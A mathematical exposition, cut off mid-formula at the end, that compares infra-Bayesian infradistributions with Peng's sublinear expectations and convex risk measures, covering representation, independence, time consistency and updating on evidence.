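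Hu and Peng (2009), in *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G-Brownian Motion*, gave a more elementary proof that starts from the finitely additive functionals of the Hahn–Banach argument. G-expectation is continuous from above on payoffs that depend on the path at only finitely many times, so the Daniell–Stone theorem turns each functional into a distribution for every finite list of times. Kolmogorov's extension theorem joins these into a distribution over whole paths. The upper expectation of the fourth power of the path's change between times s and t is a constant times |t − s|². This prevents the paths from jumping and makes the set of distributions tight, so its closure is compact.

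*Risk Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Bion-Nadal and Kervarec, 2010) shows that countably many distributions, all sharing one reference measure P, are enough to represent G-expectation. A nonnegative continuous payoff has expected value 0 under P exactly when its G-expectation is 0.

This is consistent with the absence of a reference measure because the representation covers only continuous payoffs. Suppose the volatility is an unknown constant between 1 and 2. The distributions for rational volatilities approximate all the others weakly, so they give every bounded continuous payoff the same upper expectation as the full set. A weighted average of these countably many distributions can serve as P. The event that the volatility is exactly √2 has probability 0 under P and probability 1 under the model with that volatility, but the representation doesn't cover a bet on this event because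 its payoff isn't continuous. Crisp infradistributions are also defined only on continuous payoffs, so the same construction gives each of them a countable representing set.

### The infra-Bayesian conditions

Two of Kosoy and Appel's conditions on the functional are Lipschitz continuity, with a constant L, and compact almost-support, with a compact set C for each ε. Together they are equivalent to projected compactness in the set form, which requires all the measures in H to lie in one compact set.

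To get from the functional to the measures, take any (m, b) in H and a continuous function u that is 0 on C and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. The payoff −tu agrees with the zero payoff on C and is a loss of up to t outside it. By the duality and compact almost-support,

−t·m(u) + b ≥ h(−tu) ≥ −εt,

so m(u) ≤ ε + b/t. As t grows, the offset stops mattering and m(u) ≤ ε. Since u can be as close as we like to 1 everywhere outside C, the measure m gives the outcomes outside C a weight of at most ε. The same argument with the constant payoff −t and the Lipschitz condition shows that the total mass of m is at most L. Prohorov's theorem also holds for measures with bounded mass, so these two bounds make the set of measures relatively compact.

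Conversely, suppose every m gives the outcomes outside C a weight of at most ε. If f and g agree on C, then m(f) + b and m(g) + b differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and g, and therefore so do the worst cases h(f) and h(g). Bounded mass gives the Lipschitz condition in the same way.

For a crisp infradistribution, the measures are the probability distributions in its set, so compact almost-support holds exactly when this set is relatively compact. By the theorem of Denis and colleagues, this is equivalent to continuity from above for E[f] = −h(−f). The Lipschitz condition holds automatically with L = 1. So **the crisp infradistributions on a Polish space correspond exactly, through E[f] = −h(−f), to the sublinear expectations that are continuous from above on bounded continuous payoffs**.

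### The entropic counterexample

With penalties, the step in which t grows without limit makes a difference. Let ν be the distribution on the natural numbers that gives n probability 2⁻ⁿ, and let h be the entropic functional h(f) = −ln ν(e^(−f)). The corresponding upper functional is E[f] = ln ν(e^f). If bounded payoffs fₙ decrease to f, then ν(e^(fₙ)) decreases to ν(e^f), so E is continuous from above. In finance, E is a convex risk measure with every desirable continuity property.

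But it doesn't have compact almost-support. The compact sets of natural numbers are the finite ones, so any compact set C leaves out some probability δ > 0. Take a payoff that is 0 on C and −M outside it. Its value is

h(f) = −ln(1 − δ + δe^M).

For large M this is close to −M + ln(1/δ), so the loss per unit of M tends to 1. Compact almost-support would keep that ratio below ε for every M. For C = {1, …, 10}, δ is 1/1024 and the losses are as follows.

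| Loss M outside C | Loss in value, −h(f) | Loss per unit of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 0.311 |
| 20 | 13.07 | 0.653 |
| 100 | 93.07 | 0.931 |
| 1,000 | 993.07 | 0.993 |

Moving all the probability outside C incurs a penalty of ln 1024 ≈ 6.93. When M is small, that penalty is too high for such a distribution to be the worst case. Once M is much larger than 6.93, the penalty hardly matters. With a larger C, this still happens, but at a larger M.

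The failure is also visible in the set form. The distribution that puts all its probability on n has finite relative entropy n ln 2 from ν, so H contains it for every n, with an offset that grows with n. No compact set of measures contains all these distributions. The same argument works for any reference measure that gives every natural number positive probability.

The excluded functional is easy to repair if payoffs have a limited range. The worst-case distribution μ for f has a penalised value μ(f) + R(μ, ν) of at most ν(f), because ν has penalty 0. The penalty R(μ, ν) is therefore at most ν(f) − μ(f), which can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, we can drop every distribution with a penalty above 1 without changing any value. The remaining distributions form a tight set, so the reduced functional is an infradistribution even under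 the strict condition.

### Appel's revision and the mixed topology

Cheridito and colleagues state a tightness condition separately for each payoff size M. It requires that the upper value of a payoff of M outside a compact set C, and 0 inside it, can be made arbitrarily close to the value of the zero payoff by choosing C. The entropic functional meets this condition because, for fixed M, ln(1 − δ + δe^M) goes to 0 as δ, the probability outside C, goes to 0.

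Appel later changed compact almost-support in the same way. In the revised version, C may depend on a bound r as well as on ε, and h(f) and h(g) must differ by at most ε whenever f and g agree on C and stay between −r and r. The entropic functional satisfies this condition because its values at two such payoffs differ by at most δe^(2r), which is at most ε if C is chosen so that δ ≤ εe^(−2r). For ε = 0.01, C can be the first 36 natural numbers when r = 10 and the first 296 when r = 100.

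A mistake in the proof of the duality between sets and functionals prompted the revision. Appel noticed that the lim inf functional is monotone, concave and Lipschitz but has no a-measures, and traced the problem to the choice of topology on the payoffs. The lim inf functional is not an infradistribution because it lacks compact almost-support: changing a payoff outside a finite set can change its lim inf completely. The duality still holds for functionals with compact almost-support. The bound on m(u) also applies to the linear functional that gives a tangent plane. Together with Dini's theorem, this bound provides the continuity that Daniell–Stone needs.

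The revised definition requires h to be continuous in the strict topology on bounded continuous payoffs, instead of requiring compact almost-support. A sequence of payoffs converges in this topology if it stays within fixed bounds and converges uniformly on every compact set. Appel proved that, for the functionals in the revised definition, this continuity is equivalent to the revised almost-support condition. In the set form, continuity means that, for any limit on the offset, the minimal points within that limit have measures in a compact set. For the entropic functional with this ν, a distribution with a penalty of at most 1 assigns probability at most 2.5/k to the numbers above k, so these distributions form a tight set even though the full set isn't tight.

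Nendel's mixed topology is the same topology. Appel describes the strict topology as the finest locally convex one that agrees with uniform convergence on compact sets when payoffs stay within fixed bounds. Nendel builds the mixed topology from those two ingredients, bounds and compact sets, and places it among the strict topologies. The main theorems correspond as well:

| Condition on the upper functional E | Appel's condition on h | Consequence |
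|---|---|---|
| Continuity from below | "Antiscott" continuity, along decreasing payoffs | h is a worst case over a-measures |
| Continuity from above | Continuity in the strict topology | The minimal points up to each offset limit have measures in a compact set |

The revised definition therefore changes the conclusion about penalties. Under it, the cash-additive infradistributions with h(0) = 0 are exactly the convex risk measures on bounded continuous payoffs that are continuous from above and have ρ(0) = 0. Outside the cash-additive class, the Lipschitz condition is still an extra requirement. The revised definition fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1, which limits the total mass to 1 and excludes homogeneous infradistributions that aren't crisp.

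Nendel also proves that a monotone functional on bounded continuous payoffs is continuous in the strict topology if it respects the limits of all convergent sequences. Appel worried that this could fail, because the strict topology has no metric when X isn't compact, but ruled out failure for functionals already known to have a representation by a-measures. Nendel assumes neither concavity nor such a representation.

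## Are products and independence the same in both theories?

In ordinary probability, two quantities are independent if learning one doesn't change the distribution of the other. The product of two distributions describes such a pair, and the order of the factors doesn't matter. Peng extended the product to worst-case functionals, and so did Kosoy and Appel. Their products are the same up to sign, and in both the order of the factors usually matters. The theories differ outside the cash-additive class, where adding a second stage can change the value of a payoff that depends only on the first.

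### One formula with two signs

Let f(x, y) be a payoff that depends on two outcomes. Peng values it in two steps. The first step holds x fixed and takes the upper expectation over y, which leaves a function of x alone. The second step takes the upper expectation of that function:

(E₁ ⊗ E₂)[f] = E₁[g], where g(x) = E₂[f(x, ·)].

Kosoy and Appel's direct product uses lower expectations in the same two steps:

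(h₁ × h₂)(f) = h₁(k), where k(x) = h₂(f(x, ·)).

To compare them, apply the direct product to −f. The first step gives h₂(−f(x, ·)) = −E₂[f(x, ·)] = −g(x), and the second gives h₁(−g) = −E₁[g]. So

(E₁ ⊗ E₂)[f] = −(h₁ × h₂)(−f),

which is the usual conversion between an upper and a lower expectation.

Peng defines independence by the same formula. Y is independent from X if, for every f, the upper expectation of f(X, Y) equals the upper expectation of g(X), where g(x) is the upper expectation of f(x, Y). The set of possible distributions for Y is then the same for every value of X, although the worst distribution in that set can vary with X. Peng notes that the definition suits cases where Y happens after X.

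### Why the order matters

In Peng's box of 100 balls, described in the first section, white counts as 1, black as −1 and yellow as 0. White and black each have probability p/2, where p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5. A player draws X from one such box and Y from another, and loses XY². The upper expectation of XY² is the player's worst-case expected loss.

Suppose first that Y is independent from X. It is as if a hostile banker filled the second box after seeing the first ball. If that ball is white, the player loses Y², so the banker puts in as many white and black balls as possible, for an expected loss of 0.5. If it is black, the player gains Y², so the banker puts in as few as possible, for an expected loss of −0.4. If it is yellow, the loss is 0. Before the first draw, the expected loss is therefore

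(p/2)(0.5) − (p/2)(0.4) = 0.05p,

and the banker makes this as large as possible by choosing p = 0.5 for the first box. The upper expectation is 0.025.

Now suppose X is independent from Y. The banker sees Y before filling the box for X, but X has mean 0 however the banker fills it. The expected loss is 0 for every value of Y, so the upper expectation is 0.

In the first case, the worst-case distribution makes the second ball less likely to be yellow if the first is white than if it is black. X and Y² are therefore correlated under this distribution, even though Y is independent from X in Peng's sense.

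A banker who has to fill both boxes before either draw can't create this correlation. The balls are then independent in the ordinary sense, and the expected loss is the mean of X times the mean of Y², which is 0. This third product is symmetric, and it can be lower than both sequential values. For the loss XY² + X²Y, both orders give 0.025, while filling the boxes in advance gives 0.

Kosoy and Appel also define a symmetric product, the free product, which allows any correlation. For crisp infradistributions, it contains every joint distribution that gives each ball, taken alone, one of its permitted distributions. The worst joint distribution for XY² makes the first ball white only when the second isn't yellow, and black only when the second is yellow. The player then loses 1 with probability 1/4 and never gains.

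| What the banker can do | XY² | X²Y | XY² + X²Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the box for Y after seeing X | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Fill the box for X after seeing Y | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Fill both boxes in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlate the draws freely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

### When the order doesn't matter

Under a sublinear expectation, two random variables are rarely each independent from the other. Hu (2011), in *The Independence under Sublinear Expectations*, proved that if X has an uncertain distribution, Y isn't constant, and each is independent from the other, then both are maximally distributed. The upper expectation of any payoff on X is then the payoff's supremum over a fixed closed set of outcomes, and likewise for Y. Kosoy and Appel call the corresponding infradistributions sharp when the set is compact.

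Hu's proof compares the two orders on a product u(X)v(Y). Choose u ≥ 0 so that u(X) has upper expectation 1 and lower expectation ε < 1, which is possible because the distribution of X is uncertain. The upper expectation of a·u(X) is then a if a is positive and εa if a is negative. Call this G(a). If Y is independent from X, the upper expectation of u(X)v(Y) is G(E[v(Y)]). If X is independent from Y, it is E[G(v(Y))]. So

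E[G(v(Y))] = G(E[v(Y)]).

G leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by ε. Applying it n times multiplies negative numbers by εⁿ, so in the limit only the positive parts are left:

E[max(v(Y), 0)] = max(E[v(Y)], 0).

Replacing v(Y) with v(Y) − E[v(Y)] makes the right-hand side 0, so v(Y) exceeds its upper expectation with probability 0 under every distribution in the set. Peng's box violates this condition because Y² has upper expectation 0.5 but equals 1 whenever the ball isn't yellow. Hu shows that only maximal distributions satisfy the condition for every v.

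Maximizing over x and then y gives the same result as maximizing over y and then x. *Maximally distributed random fields under sublinear expectation* (2022) extends this to any finite number of maximally distributed variables, which are independent in every order.

The order can matter even when only one of the two variables has an uncertain distribution. Suppose a player flips a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or white, then draws from a box that holds the two colours in unknown proportion. If the banker fills the box before the flip, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever the proportion. If the banker fills it after the flip, the player has no guaranteed chance of winning, because the banker can leave out the chosen colour.

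Hu's argument uses positive homogeneity, and with penalties there are other symmetric cases. Let h₁ and h₂ be entropic functionals with reference measures ν₁ and ν₂. The first step of the direct product gives k(x) = −ln ν₂(e^(−f(x, ·))), and the second step takes the exponential of −k, which undoes the logarithm:

(h₁ × h₂)(f) = −ln ν₁(e^(−k)) = −ln (ν₁ × ν₂)(e^(−f)).

This is the entropic functional for the ordinary product of the reference measures, so the order doesn't matter.

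### Kernels and one-step risk measures

In a direct product, the adversary has the same options at the second stage whatever happened at the first. Kosoy and Appel's semidirect product lets the options depend on the first outcome. It uses a kernel K, which assigns an infradistribution K(x) over the second outcome to each x:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(k), where k(x) = K(x)(f(x, ·)).

A Bayesian prior over infra-Bayesian hypotheses is a special case. Let x be the index of a hypothesis, K(x) the hypothesis, and h the prior, an ordinary probability distribution over the indices. If the payoff doesn't depend on x, its value is the average of its worst-case values under the hypotheses, weighted by h. A learner who is unsure of the prior can use a crisp h instead.

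In the set form, the adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, first picks an a-measure (m, b) and then, for each x, an a-measure (mₓ, bₓ) from K(x). The payoff's value is the integral of mₓ(f(x, ·)) + bₓ under m, plus b. The total offset is therefore

b + m(bₓ),

the first offset plus the second one integrated under m. If everything is cash-additive, the offsets are penalties, and the penalty for a joint distribution is the penalty for its first stage plus the expected penalty for its second. Relative entropy adds up over stages in the same way.

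Finance uses the same construction for positions that pay out over several periods. Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2006), in *Conditional Risk Mappings*, gave axioms for convex risk measures whose value depends on what has happened so far, and derived dynamic programming relations from them. If ρₓ is the risk measure that applies after outcome x, the requirement ρₓ(f(x, ·)) is money the owner will need later, so it enters today's position with a minus sign. Today's requirement is

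ρ(−r), where r(x) = ρₓ(f(x, ·)).

With h = −ρ and K(x) = −ρₓ, this becomes the semidirect product.

A risk measure is time-consistent if calculating the risk directly gives the same result as calculating it in two steps backwards in time (Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper, 2004, *Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes*). *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2012) shows that every time-consistent measure in discrete time is a composition of one-step measures, and represents the convex ones by one-step penalty functions. A coherent measure is time-consistent only if its set of distributions is rectangular. The two boxes filled in advance don't give a rectangular set, so no kernel can produce that symmetric product.

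Composing a standard one-step risk measure with itself can produce an unfamiliar measure. Suppose two fair coin flips decide among the four equally likely payoffs used earlier, −100, 0, 20 and 40. At level 3/4, expected shortfall gives the worse side of each flip a weight of 2/3 and the better side 1/3.

| Payoffs after first flip heads | Payoffs after first flip tails | Values after the first flip | Capital required |
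|---|---|---|---|
| −100 or 0 | 20 or 40 | −66.7 and 26.7 | 35.6 |
| −100 or 40 | 0 or 20 | −53.3 and 6.7 | 33.3 |

Expected shortfall at this level requires only 26.7 when applied once to all four payoffs. The composed measure requires more, and the amount depends on which payoffs share a first flip, even though the four probabilities are the same in both rows. So, unlike expected shortfall, the composed measure is not law invariant, meaning that it depends on more than how likely each payoff is under the reference measure.

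*Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* shows that on finite scenario trees a composition of law-invariant coherent measures can be law invariant only for the ordinary expectation and the worst case over all outcomes. Similarly, in Hu's setting, the only nonconstant variables that can be independent in both directions are those with ordinary distributions and those with maximal distributions. Allowing penalties adds the entropic measure to the expectation and the worst case. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) credits Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer with proving that the entropic measure is the only law-invariant, strongly time-consistent risk measure under a further condition called relevance.

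On infinite spaces, a kernel's infradistributions have to fit together continuously, or the first step could produce a payoff that can't be evaluated in the second. Kosoy and Appel impose three conditions: the infradistributions K(x) share a bound on their Lipschitz constants; K(x)(f) is continuous in x for each payoff f; and for each ε and each compact set of first outcomes, a single compact set of second outcomes is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for every x in the first set. Denk, Kupper and Nendel (2015), in *Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations*, instead require continuity in x and, for convex kernels, continuity from above at each x.

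For crisp kernels, the two sets of conditions are equivalent. The Lipschitz bound always holds with constant 1. To get the shared compact set of outcomes, suppose payoffs fₙ fall pointwise to 0. Their upper expectations under K(x) fall to 0 at each x and are continuous in x, so by Dini's theorem they fall uniformly over any compact set of first outcomes. The supremum of the upper expectations over that set is therefore continuous from above. By the theorem of Denis, Hu and Peng from the previous section, all the distributions involved lie in one relatively compact set, which gives the shared compact set.

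### Recovering the marginals

If a payoff depends only on the first outcome, a second stage shouldn't change its value. The semidirect product h ⋉ K first applies K(x) to the constant f(x), so the value is guaranteed to stay the same only if K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. Kosoy and Appel therefore assume that every K(x) is cash-additive when they prove that h ⋉ K has h as its first marginal. For the same reason, the direct product h₁ × h₂ has h₂ as its second marginal only if h₁(c) = c for every constant c.

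Peng doesn't need this assumption, because E[c] = c is already an axiom. That axiom is enough to recover both marginals, even for nonlinear expectations that aren't convex. For convex ones, the axiom amounts to cash-additivity, as shown earlier.

In a product, infradistributions of other kinds can change the value of a constant payoff with each added stage. The earlier example h(f) = min(2μ(f), μ(f)/2 + 1/2) gives a sure payoff of 1/3 the value 2/3. Adding a second stage with the same h raises the value to 5/6, and a third raises it to 11/12, although nothing that happens at any stage affects the payoff. As the number of stages grows, the value of every positive constant approaches 1. A sure loss doubles with each stage, so an infinite product would give it no finite value.

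### Infinite sequences

Peng's infinite product covers only payoffs that depend on finitely many stages. It gives each of these payoffs the same value as a finite product that includes those stages. Adding unused stages to the finite product doesn't change the value, because constants keep their value. The infinite product therefore doesn't cover the payoff of an agent that discounts rewards over an endless future, since that payoff depends on every stage.

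Kosoy and Appel handle such payoffs by taking a limit. They choose a nonempty compact set of outcomes for each stage. For each n, they replace the outcomes after stage n with the worst ones in those sets, and value the resulting payoff with the finite product. They prove that if the kernels are cash-additive, these values converge as n grows to a limit that doesn't depend on the compact sets chosen.

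For example, suppose a player draws from an endless row of Peng's boxes and receives 2⁻ⁿXₙ² for the nth ball, which is nothing if the ball is yellow and 2⁻ⁿ otherwise. The lower expectation of each Xₙ² is 0.4, and the weights 2⁻ⁿ sum to 1, so the value should be 0.4. The table compares two choices for the compact sets after stage n, one containing only yellow and one containing only white.

| Stages n | Value if all later balls are yellow | Value if all later balls are white |
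|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.3996 | 0.4006 |

A later infra-Bayesian proof, *Proofs Theorem 1*, replaces cash-additivity with two weaker conditions and also requires some continuity and compactness. The kernels must be 1-Lipschitz and must never lower a constant, so K(x)(c) ≥ c. Adding stages then never lowers the value of a payoff already decided. This is the main step in showing that the limit exists, although it may be infinite.

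For infradistributions on all bounded payoffs, these conditions are no weaker than cash-additivity. As shown earlier, a 1-Lipschitz infradistribution satisfies h(c) = c for every c ≤ 1. For c > 1, the Lipschitz condition gives h(c) ≤ c and the new condition gives h(c) ≥ c. So h(c) = c for every constant c, and h is cash-additive. The conditions are weaker than cash-additivity when payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, or when the functional need not satisfy h(0) = 0.

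Denk and colleagues construct infinite products with a nonlinear version of Kolmogorov's extension theorem. They start with a convex expectation for each finite collection of stages and require these expectations to be consistent, so that adding a stage that doesn't affect a payoff doesn't change the payoff's value. If each expectation is continuous from above, every linear functional with a finite penalty gives an ordinary distribution over whole sequences, by the same two classical theorems that Hu and Peng used for G-expectation. The result is an expectation for all bounded measurable payoffs on sequences, and it is the only extension that is both continuous from below and continuous from above on limits of decreasing finite-stage payoffs.

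Because of this uniqueness, the two constructions agree on bounded continuous payoffs when there are countably many stages. Kosoy and Appel's product matches the finite products, and it is continuous from above because it has compact almost-support. Extending it to measurable payoffs by the method of Denk and colleagues gives a functional with all the properties that uniqueness requires.

Denk and colleagues, however, assume only continuity from above, so their theorem applies to entropic functionals on the natural numbers, which Kosoy and Appel's original almost-support condition excludes. They also allow any number of stages, including a continuum of times.

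The same extension can come from more than one set of distributions. Consider infinite sequences of zeros and ones. One set contains every distribution over them, and another contains only those that give the all-zero sequence probability 0. Both sets allow every distribution over the first n terms, for every n. A bet on the all-zero sequence has upper expectation 1 under the first set and 0 under the second. But this bet's payoff isn't continuous, and the two sets give every continuous payoff the same value, so they define the same infradistribution.

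In continuous time, it still matters whether the adversary can react to earlier outcomes. Denk and colleagues consider random paths with normally distributed steps whose means and variances lie in known ranges. Fixing these parameters in advance, separately for each step, gives a consistent family and hence an expectation over whole paths. This expectation differs from Peng's G-expectation, which they obtain by composing kernels that let the volatility depend on the path so far.

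## How should a worst-case belief be updated on evidence?

Updating revises a belief once evidence has ruled out some outcomes. Bayes' rule does this for a single probability distribution. For a worst case over many distributions, there are several candidate rules, and the simplest can lead people to abandon plans they made before seeing the evidence.

### A plan that doesn't survive the evidence

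In the Ellsberg urn, red has probability 1/3 and black has an unknown probability p between 0 and 2/3. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells the player only that it isn't yellow. The player then chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black.

The obvious approach is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which economists call full Bayesian updating. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The worst-case value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player bets on red.

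Now suppose the player has a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black amounts to a bet on black or yellow, worth 2/3, while a plan to bet on red amounts to a bet on red or yellow, worth 1/3, so the player plans to bet on black. But after the player hears "not yellow", full Bayesian updating again gives 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player switches to red.

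A person is dynamically consistent if a plan that was best before the evidence arrived is still best afterward. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version of this example and point out that a player who foresees the switch would rather not hear the evidence. The player's position is worth 2/3 without the announcement and 1/3 with it, so the player would pay up to 1/3 to avoid free information.

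Pires (2002) defends full Bayesian updating in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, deriving it from axioms and arguing that it suits a cautious person, who wouldn't discard a distribution without being sure it is wrong. The main alternative, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most probable. In the urn example, only p = 2/3 remains, which gives 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. Under this rule the ticket holder sticks to the plan, but a player without a ticket, who preferred red to black before the draw, switches to black.

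An update rule that depends only on what can still happen cannot preserve both plans. After learning "not yellow", the player with the ticket and the player without it face the same choice with the same information, so such a rule must give them the same preference, but the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem require different ones.

Hanany and Klibanoff describe the conflict in terms of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction. Consequentialism means that once an event has occurred, payoffs outside it no longer matter. Reduction means that people care only about which outcome leads to which payoff, not about the stages in which they learn the outcome. Under standard assumptions, the three principles together imply expected utility with Bayes' rule. Finance keeps all three by restricting the sets of distributions and the order in which information may arrive, while infra-Bayesianism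 gives up consequentialism.

### Rectangular sets

A set of distributions is rectangular for a given piece of news if combining one member's probability of the news with another member's conditional probabilities after it always gives a member of the set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that full Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent when the set is rectangular. Freddy Delbaen studied such sets for finance in 2006 and called them m-stable.

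Rectangularity works because it lets us find the worst case in two steps, backwards in time. Let s be the probability of "not yellow". If the set is rectangular, the adversary can choose s and the conditional probabilities separately. A bet's value before the news then rises whenever its conditional value rises, provided s is positive. Payoffs on yellow therefore can't affect which bet is better on the remaining colours.

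The urn's set isn't rectangular for this news, because p determines both s, the probability of "not yellow", and the conditional probability of red. At p = 0, s is 1/3 and red has conditional probability 1. At p = 2/3, s is 1 and red has conditional probability 1/3. To make the set rectangular, we have to let the two probabilities vary independently between 1/3 and 1. This expands the segment in the triangle of distributions into a quadrilateral with two new corners. One gives red probability 1, and the other gives red 1/9, black 2/9 and yellow 2/3.

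| Bet | Worst case over the urn's set | Worst case over the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The ticket holder now plans from the start to bet on red and has no reason to switch later. But this removes one of the preferences that the set was meant to explain, since a bet on black or yellow is now worse than a bet on red or yellow. The enlarged set also allows other proportions of red balls, even though the ticket holder knows that exactly a third are red.

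Hanany and Klibanoff use a narrower set, in which p ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12 (with the colours renamed to match this urn). Making the set rectangular lowers the value of black or yellow from 0.667 to 0.571, while red or yellow stays at 0.583. The loss is much smaller, but the preference still reverses.

For risk measures, the same calculation shows that two ways of computing capital can disagree. The bet on black or yellow is worth 1 after "yellow" and, under full Bayesian updating, 0 after "not yellow". The worst case for those two later values is that "not yellow" is certain, so the two-step value is 0, while the direct value is 2/3. The two values agree if the risk measure is time-consistent. Composing the urn's one-step measures produces a time-consistent measure with the values in the right-hand column. Peng's g-expectations, which come from a backward stochastic differential equation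 in continuous time, are also time-consistent.

Whether the set must be enlarged depends on what the player learns first. Suppose the player learns whether the ball is red. Red has probability 1/3 in every distribution, and if the ball isn't red, the conditional probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1. The urn's original set is rectangular for this news, so full Bayesian updating is consistent without any enlargement.

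Rectangular sets therefore suit a regulator who knows the reporting dates in advance and can accept some extra caution. They suit a learner less well if it can't predict which observations it will make. *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) distinguishes the probabilistic information an agent is given from the set of priors it uses, and finds that dynamic consistency implies that the set of priors is rectangular. On that view, the player can know the share of red balls and still evaluate bets with a set that includes priors based on other shares.

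### Moving the ruled-out payoff into the offset

Kosoy and Appel keep the original set and make the payoff on the ruled-out outcomes an input to the update. Let g be this off-event payoff, and write [f, g] for the payoff that equals f on the observed event and g outside it. The updated functional is

h′(f) = (h[f, g] − h[0, g]) / P, where P = h[1, g] − h[0, g].

The numerator is the amount that f adds to the value of g alone. Dividing by P restores the normalisation h′(1) = 1. If h is an ordinary expectation, g cancels and the formula becomes the usual conditional expectation.

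Dynamic consistency follows from rearranging the formula:

h[f, g] = h[0, g] + P·h′(f).

If P is positive, h′(f) is higher exactly when the value before the evidence is higher. The updated functional therefore ranks all payoffs on the event as the player ranked them in advance, with g as the payoff elsewhere.

In the set form, the update acts on each a-measure separately. The value of [f, g] under (m, b) has a part that depends on f, which comes from the outcomes still possible, and a part that doesn't. The second part is b plus the integral of g over the ruled-out outcomes. Call that integral m_out(g), and let m_in be the restriction of m to the observed event. Then

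(m, b) becomes (m_in, b + m_out(g) − h[0, g]) / P.

The ruled-out outcomes lose their weight, and their expected payoff is added to the offset. Subtracting h[0, g] then makes the smallest offset 0 again.

For the urn and the evidence "not yellow", with g between 0 and 1, the formula gives

h′(f) = (f(red) + 2·min(f(black), g)) / (1 + 2g).

The minimum arises because the adversary chooses between black and yellow balls. If black pays more than yellow, the worst urn has no black balls, and if it pays less, no yellow balls. The table lists the two a-measures that determine the result, one from each end of the range of p.

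| Payoff g on yellow | From p = 0 | From p = 2/3 | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | weight 1 on red, b = 0 | weight 1 on red and 2 on black, b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | weight 1/2 on red, b = 1/2 | weight 1/2 on red and 1 on black, b = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | weight 1/3 on red, b = 2/3 | weight 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black, b = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A player without a ticket has g = 0 and prefers red, while the ticket holder has g = 1 and prefers black, and both keep to their plans.

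When g = 0, red has the value 1 because a bet on red was worth as much before the draw as a bet on "not yellow", namely 1/3, and not because the player has become certain of red. The update measures every payoff relative to what a payment of 1 on the whole event was worth before the draw.

### Why the result isn't coherent

The urn's infradistribution is crisp, so its risk measure is coherent. None of the three updated versions gives a coherent risk measure. Cash-additivity fails with g = 0, where a sure gain of 1 has the value 1 but a sure loss of 1 has the value −3, and with g = 1, where a sure payoff of 2 has the value 4/3.

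This happens because a payment on every remaining outcome was a bet on "not yellow" before the evidence, rather than a sure payment, and the worst-case probability of "not yellow" depends on the other payoffs. For the player without a ticket, that probability is 1/3 if the bet is a gain, because the worst urn has as many yellow balls as possible, and 1 if it is a loss, because the worst urn then has none. The factor of 3 is the ratio of these two probabilities.

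When g = 0, the masses range from 1 to 3 and there are no offsets, so the infradistribution is homogeneous. When g = 1, the masses range from 1/3 to 1 and the offsets bring λ + b to 1, so it is cohomogeneous. The failure does not show in these two cases if payoffs stay between 0 and 1, since h′ then agrees with a single distribution. For g = 0, that distribution makes red certain, and for g = 1, it gives red 1/3 and black 2/3.

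With g = 1/2 it shows up even on that range. A prize of 1/2 on black is worth 1/2, and so is a prize of 1, while a bet with no prize is worth 0. Suppose a set of probability distributions gave the same ranking, and let q be the lowest probability of black in that set. The three bets would then be worth q/2, q and 0. The first two are equal only if q = 0, and then all three are equal. So no set of probability distributions on red and black can represent the updated preferences, and the theory needs a-measures with other masses and offsets.

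Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no rule that always turns a maxmin preference into another maxmin preference can preserve the complete ranking of the available bets that agree outside the event. Such a rule can only guarantee that the chosen plan remains best. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian rule preserves the complete ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the preferences it produces needn't be maxmin.

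### Noisy evidence and Bayes' rule over hypotheses

Evidence often favours some outcomes without excluding any. Let L(x) be the probability of the observation if the outcome is x. For such evidence, Kosoy and Appel replace [f, g] with the mixture Lf + (1 − L)g, where g is the payoff if the observation isn't made. Suppose a witness always reports "not yellow" when the ball is red or black, but also reports it a quarter of the time when the ball is yellow. With g = 0, this report raises the value of the bet on red from 1/3 to 2/3, whereas a reliable witness's report would raise it to 1.

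Mixtures of this kind also matter on infinite spaces, where infradistributions are defined only on continuous payoffs. A payoff that switches from f to g at the boundary of an event may not be continuous, but the mixture is continuous whenever L, f and g are. Such discontinuities are rarely a problem for a learner with finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, because the event that its history begins in a certain way has no boundary at which the payoff could jump.

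If g stays the same, a learner can update on two events in either order, or on both at once, and get the same result, because each method uses f on the outcomes in both events and g on all the others.

Kosoy and Appel's main theorem on updating concerns a learner with several hypotheses. Let hypothesis i be an infradistribution hᵢ with prior probability ζᵢ, and let h be the average of the hᵢ with these weights. Define Pᵢ for each hypothesis as above. Averaging the rearranged formula over the hypotheses gives

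h[f, g] = Σ ζᵢhᵢ[0, g] + Σ ζᵢPᵢhᵢ′(f).

Subtracting h[0, g] removes the first sum, and dividing by P = Σ ζᵢPᵢ leaves

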